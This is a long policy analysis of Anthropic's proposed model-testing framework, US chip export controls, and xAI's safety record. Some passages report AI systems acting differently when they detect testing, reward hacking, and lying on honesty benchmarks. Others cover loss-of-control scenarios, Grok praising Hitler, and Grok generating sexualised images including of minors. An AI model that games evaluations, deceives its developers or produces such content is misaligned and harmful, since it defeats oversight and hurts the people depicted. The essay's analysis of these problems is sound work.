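For general-purpose models, the financial tests mostly determine which companies qualify, because almost any company that meets one of them could easily pass the computation threshold too.

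### The comparison with aviation

Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison is partly reasonable. Models, like aeroplanes, are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Passengers can't inspect an engine, and an airline under pressure to cut fares might skimp on maintenance, so an outside inspector makes flying safer without abolishing it.

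The FAA must approve an airliner's design before passengers fly in it, but the framework does not clearly require a favourable evaluation before a model's release. A developer could publish its own test results, release the model, and get the evaluator's opinion with the next six-monthly report. Amodei writes that regulators should be able to block or reverse a release, but nobody can reverse one once thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights.

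AI models are also harder to test than aeroplanes. Engineers know a great deal about how wings fail, and a model, unlike an aeroplane, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the science of testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars, and his later evidence about Sonnet 4.5 makes the difference look larger.

Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes, but waiting to learn from a pandemic would be far too harmful. A self-improving model can endanger many people while it is still in the laboratory, unlike an aeroplane in a hangar.

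Amodei accepts that the comparison may not last. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", threatening humanity as well as public safety, and that governments may then need more aggressive rules. He doesn't want to write those rules yet, for the same reason he didn't want detailed rules in 2024. The plan again relies on a timely warning, this time about a danger that people might not survive. He wants governments to prepare now so that they can respond faster. One way would be to pass the stricter rules now but have them take effect only if tests produce specified results.

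### David Sacks and regulatory capture

404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was hurting startups, according to Pietsch. That was an exaggeration, at least for SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it only three weeks before Newsom signed it.

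Amodei replied by pointing to SB 53's revenue exemption. Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that startups still dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden. For example, a large customer might ask a small supplier to meet the same standards as a big one. That would be a nuisance, but it would be unlikely to shut small suppliers out of the market.

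The argument resumed in August 2026, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and hold the United States back against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that some Chinese AI rules are stricter than American ones. Sacks's objection about queues is fair if applied to a strict copy of the FAA, but weaker against the framework, which lets developers release models without waiting for an agency's permission.

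A stronger version of the capture charge concerns companies like Developer A. If complying with the framework cost $20 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $44 billion, but all of A's. A, Anthropic's newest challenger, could afford this because it spends $2 billion on research, but the money would give it nothing that Anthropic does not already have.

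Other details fit the charge badly because they would make the framework an inefficient way to keep out competitors. Penalties based on revenue would cost the largest companies most, and a power to block the most dangerous models would threaten Anthropic's own best products. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it".

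### Critics who want more

Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi liked much of the January essay but criticised it for playing down the central danger and dismissing people more worried than Amodei. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but argues that by building AI they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

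Answering a similar question in 2023, Amodei said that AI's benefits would be profound, that the United States' adversaries would not give up the technology even if it did, and that safety research often needs powerful models. These arguments support having a careful company at the frontier. They don't show that it should ask for mild rules, and stricter rules for everyone would make its caution less of a disadvantage.

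The complaint that Anthropic wants to turn its own practices into law is largely true of its 2025 positions. Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and Senator Wiener's office also described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments. The law still restricts Anthropic, because it requires the company to have a published plan and follow it. Anthropic can change that plan, and it has revised its voluntary safety policy many times. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

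The voluntary policy already includes risk reports and external review, so the same criticism applies to much of the 2026 framework. It does not apply to the blocking power or the penalties, which no company can impose on itself.

Evaluators' independence is a more serious problem. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that writes a harsh review may lose its next contract. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests public ratings, random assignment and a common industry fund to pay for the work, but mostly as options. Its firm requirement is that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer, and it is unclear whether a fee counts as one.

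In aviation, the FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, an arrangement that congressional investigators criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Anthropic says that a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. Until one can, legislators could require random assignment and pooled funding from the start. Neither would be hard to organise with so few developers to evaluate.

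## Chip export controls: the case Anthropic makes and the interests involved

The testing rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would bind developers subject to American law but would do little about a laboratory in Beijing. To address laboratories like that, Anthropic relies on chip export controls, about which it disagrees with much of its industry.

### The rules in December 2026

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and other countries that are under an American arms embargo. Exporters need a licence, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that this requirement also covers sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

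The government has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. It began reviewing orders case by case, subject to a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Renting computing power was the largest legal gap in the chip controls. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around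 the controls.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American buyers, and formally repeals most of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule.

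The limit equals roughly 760 H200s. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would take more than four years to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the American state laws. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power to run experiments or serve customers, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model. They could spread their work over many unconnected data centres, though large training runs are hard to divide that way.

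Congress may soon go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
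- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

None of the three was law on 4 December.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei made the fullest case for the controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at low cost. Together with his later essays, it amounts to four premises:

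1. **Computing power.** It largely decides who leads in AI.
2. **Control.** Chips are the input that governments can withhold.
3. **Authoritarian power.** A lead for an authoritarian state would be dangerous in itself.
4. **Time.** A lead for democracies gives them time to make AI safe.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei bases his case for the importance of computing power on scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, he argued, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and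 perhaps take a commanding lead. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have the technology, at least for a time.

In the essay that Anthropic published with its June 2026 proposals, Amodei imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He wrote that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also feared that AI could make repression permanent. He wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries, and called MATCH and OVERWATCH "a good first step".

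The premise about time comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, not from either essay discussed above. Amodei argued there that withholding chips from China for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. The stated goal in the first of the other two essays is to prevent China from gaining military dominance.

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to restrict the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and to require anti-smuggling agreements with countries that host very large data centres. It also supported the Diffusion Rule.

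### One lead, two dangers

Authoritarian power and unsafe racing are different threats. The first is that a government uses AI to conquer or repress people, and the AI works as intended. The second is that developers rush, and one of them releases or loses control of an inadequately tested system, which would do much the same harm whichever country it came from.

Chip controls address the first threat directly, if they work. They help with the second only if American companies use the extra time for safety. In January 2025 Amodei hoped that the United States could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. Anthropic now counts such automated research among its four catastrophic risks. A year later he wanted to use the lead to proceed more cautiously. The same months can't serve both purposes. If a country with a 20-month lead spends 12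 months on testing, its lead shrinks to eight months.

The record so far isn't encouraging, because the race that Hassabis complained of in July 2026 was partly among American companies, which were already ahead. A shortage of chips in China does not stop OpenAI from trying to release a model before Google. The fourth premise therefore depends on a domestic law that makes every American developer use some of the lead for safety, and Anthropic, to its credit, asks for one. If a company wanted the controls but no such law, its argument would be mostly about China and hardly about safety.

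Controls may also make the second threat worse. A government that can't buy chips has more reason to steal model weights and skip tests to catch up, and less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. But a laboratory that is far behind is less likely to be the first to build something uncontrollable, and American legislators will find it easier to accept delays at home if China can't use them to overtake, though the controls don't ensure that anyone will be more cautious.

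A monopoly has its own dangers. Amodei worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he would require members of his democratic coalition to reject AI-powered repression. But it is hard to see who could expel the strongest member for breaking that rule, since it would control the most chips.

### Smuggling

Amodei argued in 2025 that smuggling would not defeat the controls. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and many of them were legal when Nvidia sold them.

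Later reporting puts the figure close to Amodei's limit. Alongside its *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, The Information advertised an exclusive on more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The exclusive connects those sales to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. At Amodei's price, $7 billion would buy about 350,000 Hopper chips, which is seven times DeepSeek's reported stock but well short of millions. In Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

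Anthropic and Nvidia no longer disagree about whether chips are being smuggled into China. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in a false pregnancy bump and packed them with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". On 3 December 2026 Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

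### Efficiency and the size of the lead

DeepSeek reported training a GPT-4-level model for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes this as a challenge to assumptions about what frontier AI requires. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently.

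Amodei replied that efficiency doesn't reduce the value of chips, because companies put the savings into training smarter models. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a given model about fourfold each year, so DeepSeek's low cost was roughly in line with the trend. American companies could also adopt DeepSeek's methods, and had more chips to use them on.

His figures allow a rough estimate of what a chip shortage does. Suppose American companies have *r* times as much computing power as a Chinese laboratory, both know the same methods, and those methods become *g* times more efficient each year. The Chinese laboratory then matches today's American models after

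ln r / ln g years

| American advantage in computing power | Delay if efficiency grows 4× a year | Delay if efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 29 months | 18 months |

Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would mean a delay of six to ten months under the formula. He judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. This agreement gives the formula some support, but it is a single case, and the formula leaves out differences in talent and data.

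The controls don't account for the whole delay, since American companies also had more money. Amodei himself wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than its American competitors. A fair estimate for early 2025 is that the controls delayed the best Chinese laboratories by zero to about nine months. Strict enforcement that produced a tenfold advantage might raise the delay to 20 months. At the rate of progress Amodei estimates, a three-year lead would take a 64-fold advantage. If AI began to speed up its own development, a shorter lead could matter as much, but faster efficiency gains would also shrink the lead.

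In 2025 Amodei expected the controls to greatly widen the gap in chips with the next generation of data centres. It was hard to tell from later models whether they had. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Rented or smuggled chips may explain some of this. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which chip controls do not prevent.

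Supporters of the controls can attribute every Chinese success to a loophole. That explanation has been reasonable while renting was legal, but it can't be reasonable forever. If the November rule and the three bills take full effect and Chinese models are still less than a year behind in 2028, then either computing power matters less than Amodei thinks or governments can't withhold it.

### Chips made in China

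Amodei wrote in 2025 that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. He said Huawei's best chips were much less capable than Nvidia's. He also saw no noteworthy cluster of Huawei chips outside China, which suggested to him that the company was struggling to supply even its own country.

The American government has been overconfident about export controls before. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also finds that officials underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. This wastes electricity and money, but a government that regards AI as a military necessity may accept the waste.

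Controls on chips give Chinese buyers a reason to help Huawei improve, so they work best alongside controls on chipmaking machines, which are harder to copy than chips and much harder to smuggle. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Of the three bills, MATCH probably matters most for how long an American lead would last.

### Where the other companies stand

In its March 2025 comments to the White House, OpenAI proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's tiers of countries, moving more countries into the most trusted tier and shutting China out. Strict controls are consistent with its fear of China overtaking the United States, which it also used to argue for federal preemption. Google objected to the rule that month because of the burden on American cloud companies.

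The companies split more clearly over the three bills. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove all three from the defence bill. Anthropic supported them and left the association, as Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. ITI called its opposition the "broad consensus position" of its members. This is evidence of OpenAI's and Google's positions, but weaker evidence than a letter signed by the companies themselves. xAI has played no prominent part in the dispute.

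Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the controls. Huang argues that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first. This argument has some merit, since developers who learn Nvidia's software tend to keep buying its chips, and China is easier to pressure if it depends on an American supplier. But the same argument would justify selling almost anything short of the newest product, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips alone. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying in September to remove or soften the chip provisions.

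### Who gains and who pays

*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state media article, accuses Anthropic of commercial motives. Chinese companies give away models that compete with Claude, and a shortage of chips would hold those companies back. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei denied in July that Anthropic had lobbied to ban open-weight models. He doesn't need such a ban to benefit, since chip controls would weaken the strongest developers of those models. The controls might also make chips cheaper for Anthropic by removing some of the other bidders.

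The costs fall mostly on other companies. Nvidia loses sales, and Google may lose cloud customers. Both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so Anthropic takes some risk by annoying them. The risk looks modest, though, because both bought more Anthropic stock in November, two months after the company left ITI.

Commercial interest does not easily explain Anthropic's support for export controls. OpenAI competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek as directly as Anthropic does and would gain just as much from their lack of chips, yet it stayed in an association that was fighting the bills. Amodei also asked the Senate in July 2023 to secure the chip supply chain, when no Chinese laboratory was a serious competitor to Anthropic. Anthropic later gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, by Amodei's account, when it stopped serving Chinese-controlled firms, although that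 also made it harder for them to copy Claude.

Anthropic also left ITI three months after the June 2026 export-control order on its own models. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness". Anthropic continued to support stronger export controls on chips after the order.

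On balance, this evidence suggests that Anthropic believes what it says about authoritarian power. It is much weaker evidence that the company would give up some of a lead for safety, because supporting limits on Chinese laboratories does not require Anthropic to slow its own work.

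## Elon Musk and xAI: stated fears of extinction and the company's conduct

Musk has warned the public about AI since 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. xAI now has the weakest safety record of the four companies discussed here.

### Twelve years of warnings

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line that Fortune (2023) quoted in an article about Musk's own AI company.

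In March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. On 28 April 2026, he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). That September, he answered Amodei's call for slower development by posting "Dario is right" on X, and repeated his claim that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

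A legislator can learn from the comparison with nuclear weapons how bad the outcome might be, but not how it would happen. Musk came closer to a threat model in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that developers who make an AI "politically correct", so that it says things it doesn't believe, could drive it insane and cause it to do terrible things. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its operators ordered it to take astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn about it, so HAL decided to kill them and take their bodies there.

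Part of this is reasonable, since training a model to contradict its own evidence might well teach it to deceive. But Patel pointed out that most of the computation in training goes into solving problems, where a model can learn to cheat without anyone asking it to lie about politics.

### Would a curious AI keep people alive?

Musk's remedy dates from April 2023, when he announced a plan for "TruthGPT". An AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, he argued, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to the way humans treat chimpanzees, according to The Decoder (2023). In July he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune (2023)). With what he added in 2026, the argument has five premises:

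1. People will not be able to control an AI far more intelligent than they are, so its values have to be good.
2. A developer can give an AI the lasting aim of understanding the universe.
3. An AI with that aim will be truthful, and curious about everything, including people.
4. It will find humanity more interesting than anything it could put in humanity's place.
5. It will therefore let people live, and live well.

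Musk told Patel it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" once machines had a million times as much intelligence as people. Many safety researchers would accept this premise, but it is at least as good a reason not to build such machines. Rob Bensinger, whom Zvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that people can still call for an international ban on superintelligence. To justify xAI on the grounds that control will be lost, Musk also has to show that a ban would fail.

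A developer may fail to instil the aim if the model learns to reward hack, which means earning its reward without doing the task. Patel asked how xAI would prevent this. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a rocket with a design error blows up. A successful launch shows that the AI understood the physics, but not that it told its developers the truth, and an AI needs accurate beliefs to deceive people well. Musk's better answer was to build tools that trace a deceptive thought to its origin inside the model. He praised Anthropic's work on this and said xAI was working on it too.

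Patel also doubted that truthfulness brings good values with it, because physicists made real discoveries under Hitler and Stalin. Musk replied that a scientist trapped in such a system can do physics without believing in it. That is true, but it supports Patel's point, because if an honest physicist can build rockets for the Nazis, honesty about physics doesn't determine what someone will do with it.

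Musk defends the premise about interest by comparing Earth with Mars, which has "a bunch of rocks". The relevant comparison is with whatever a superintelligence could make out of Earth. When Patel raised this, Musk said that eliminating humanity would give the AI only a tiny increase in robots, and it would lose everything it might have learned from people. This is the strongest part of the theory, because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so machines spread around the sun would give up almost nothing by leaving it alone. But before they spread that far, Earth would be nearly all they had. Musk also assumes that the extra robots would be identical, and as Zvi notes, an AI that valued variety could make them different.

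The last premise is the weakest, because an AI could find people interesting without treating them kindly. Scientists kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades because they were curious about them, and chimpanzees are endangered in the wild. Dazed (2023) similarly objected that human curiosity about nature has not saved the rainforests. A curious AI might learn what it wanted from a few thousand people, or might wonder how they would cope with a famine. Zvi adds that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could find out most easily if humanity went nowhere.

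Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities". His estimates imply a roughly 80% chance that humanity survives. For the theory to account for that entire chance, each of its last four premises would have to be about 95% likely, given the ones before it. Humanity might also survive for some other reason.

The theory is an argument about how to train an AI, so even if it were right, no request to government would follow from it. At most it supports opposing laws that would make models say false things, and it gives Musk a reason to build superintelligence himself.

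### A new competitor in the race

Musk announced TruthGPT less than a month after the Future of Life Institute published the letter. He launched xAI in July 2023, when the six-month pause would still have been in effect, and said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune (2023)). He did not technically break the pause he had asked for, since it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had none that year. But he had joined what the signatories mainly objected to, an out-of-control race between laboratories. In 2024, by its own account, xAI built a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

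Some early evidence suggested that Musk meant xAI to be careful. Before xAI's launch event, Dan Hendrycks agreed to advise the company on safety. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement.

### The risk framework and its limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. According to Fortune (2025), it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report. It published a model card the following month.

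xAI's risk framework was also late. The xAI (2025) draft of 20 February covered only models that the company had not yet begun to develop. xAI planned to update it within three months and took six. The final version, xAI (2025), set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

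The biological limit is looser than it sounds. If a model answered just under 5% of restricted questions and each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The honesty limit is worse, because a model that lied in 49% of the cases in the MASK test would have passed. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of whether a model would try to escape or seize power. But Musk's own theory is that honesty is what makes an AI safe, so one would expect his company to set the strictest honesty standard in the industry.

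xAI has since changed its framework more in response to laws than to Musk's warnings. In August 2025, the company was particularly concerned with requests that might lead to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The December version (xAI, 2025) adopted the broader definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

The version of 30 June 2026 follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and, as a result, adds harmful manipulation to xAI's list of risks (xAI, 2026). xAI had signed only that chapter, which deals with catastrophes, in July 2025, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. In December the company had judged its models less capable of cyberattacks than a human professional, but by June it wrote that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help.

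In the June version, xAI makes a firmer promise than in the earlier ones, to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the document no longer contains either numerical limit, so outsiders have no figure to check. xAI also still describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", two months after Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone. A danger can be both enormous and hard to specify, but a company that shared its founder's fear would have a strong reason to work on specifying it.

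### How outsiders rated xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave xAI an F in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the American A-to-F scale.

| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |

xAI fell to seventh of nine companies, from fourth of eight with a D in the previous edition in December 2025. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breach of the company's thresholds to release decisions.

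The grade uses evidence collected up to 3 June, before xAI published its newest framework. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, so the institute may have mistaken secrecy for carelessness. But the institute published the pause letter that Musk signed, so it does not dismiss his fears.

According to Zvi, the members of xAI's safety team had left by February 2026. Musk responded that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. He has a point about teams that can't stop a release, but he could give a safety team at xAI that power.

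### Grok's failures in public

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The episode fits poorly with Musk's theory that political correctness drives an AI mad, because removing some of it did not make Grok more truthful. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that xAI's safety record was concerning, as Field reported in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*.

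A more harmful failure followed early in 2026, when Grok generated over a million sexualised images, including manipulated images of minors, according to the OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). The entry, from a database of AI incidents, also cites former employees who criticised weakened safety measures that Musk had reportedly encouraged. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its age checks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations in January.

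Neither episode came close to a catastrophe by SB 53's standard. They matter here because xAI relies on the same kinds of safeguards (refusals and filters) to keep Grok from helping with biological weapons. Sexual images of minors are among the most foreseeable misuses of an image generator. If xAI didn't prevent those, it is doubtful that it can anticipate less obvious misuses.

### From the White House to the courts

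Musk backed Donald Trump's campaign for president in July 2024 and supported California's SB 1047 the next month. He became a White House adviser in 2025 and left Washington that May. In September he called the government basically unfixable, according to The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025). That belief would be a coherent reason to stop asking for a regulator, even for someone who still fears what the regulator was supposed to prevent.

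Musk's commercial interests grew over the same period. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Fortune). His companies also hold billions of dollars in government contracts, according to KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*. In September xAI joined the voluntary White House accord on AI safety.

xAI has gone to court to challenge a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. In 2026 California asked the appeals court to uphold that refusal (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Federal preemption of state AI laws would benefit a company in xAI's position. But the disclosure law has little to do with extinction, so the lawsuit is poor evidence about which rules on catastrophic risks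 xAI would accept.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He later sued the company, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. OpenAI replied that it needed the money to compete, and pointed out that Musk had started a competitor.

The trial began in April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, and observed that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company "in the exact same space" (Fortune, 2026). Musk kept returning to the subject anyway. "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," he testified, according to TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’*. Less than three months earlier, he had told Patel that nobody could expect to keep control of machines far more intelligent than people.

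On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a competing business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict therefore doesn't help establish either side's motives.

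xAI lost a second case against OpenAI in June. A judge dismissed its claim that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Musk is afraid and means xAI to be the safer developer | xAI does better than its competitors on safety, above all on honesty |
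| Musk is afraid, but competition matters more to him | He supports limits that bind everyone and accepts few that bind only xAI; safeguards arrive late |
| The warnings serve his rivalry with OpenAI | They begin with the rivalry, concentrate on OpenAI and stop when they no longer hurt it |
| His view has changed | His estimate of the danger falls, or he proposes a different remedy |

xAI's founding fits the idea that it is the safer developer, but very little it has done since does. Its limit on dishonesty allowed it to release a model that lied in nearly half of its honesty tests, and it then removed that limit. Musk could answer that the Future of Life Institute grades paperwork, whereas xAI's safety comes from making Grok seek the truth, but that reply would be fair only if Grok had been unusually honest.

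Rivalry cannot have caused Musk's warnings, because he was already making them in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. SB 1047 would have bound xAI as well as OpenAI, and in September Musk publicly supported Amodei, who runs another competitor. But rivalry probably explains some of what Musk did with his fear, such as presenting a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure as a matter of human survival.

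There is some evidence that Musk's view has changed. In the February interview, in a passage that Zvi reproduces, he said he was "not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about". His priority was for consciousness and intelligence to spread, ideally with humans "along for the ride". Someone with that priority might be less horrified than most people by a future run entirely by machines. But in April and September he described the danger much as he had in 2014. His remedy has changed more than his fear. In 2023 he wanted to stop, in February 2026 he wanted to give the AI good values, and by September he was agreeing with someone who wanted to slow down.

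The best explanation is that Musk's fear is real but competition outweighs it, which accounts for the late framework, the missing safety report and the support for limits on the whole industry. However, Musk is under less pressure than his competitors. He controls SpaceX, so he can't say that shareholders forced him to hurry. He could say, as every developer does, that slowing down alone would only let someone else take the lead. That is a serious argument for training the next model, but it doesn't excuse dropping an honesty limit or publishing a model card six weeks late, because these give a company almost no competitive advantage.

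Karpf accepts that Amodei believes his own warnings but does not accept that Musk believes his. That judgment goes further than the evidence. A doctor who smokes is inconsistent but may sincerely believe that smoking kills. To show that Musk is insincere, a critic would need something like private messages in which he dismisses the risk, or a pattern of warning about it only when doing so is profitable. xAI's conduct is good evidence that his fear carries little weight in the company's decisions, but much weaker evidence that he isn't afraid.

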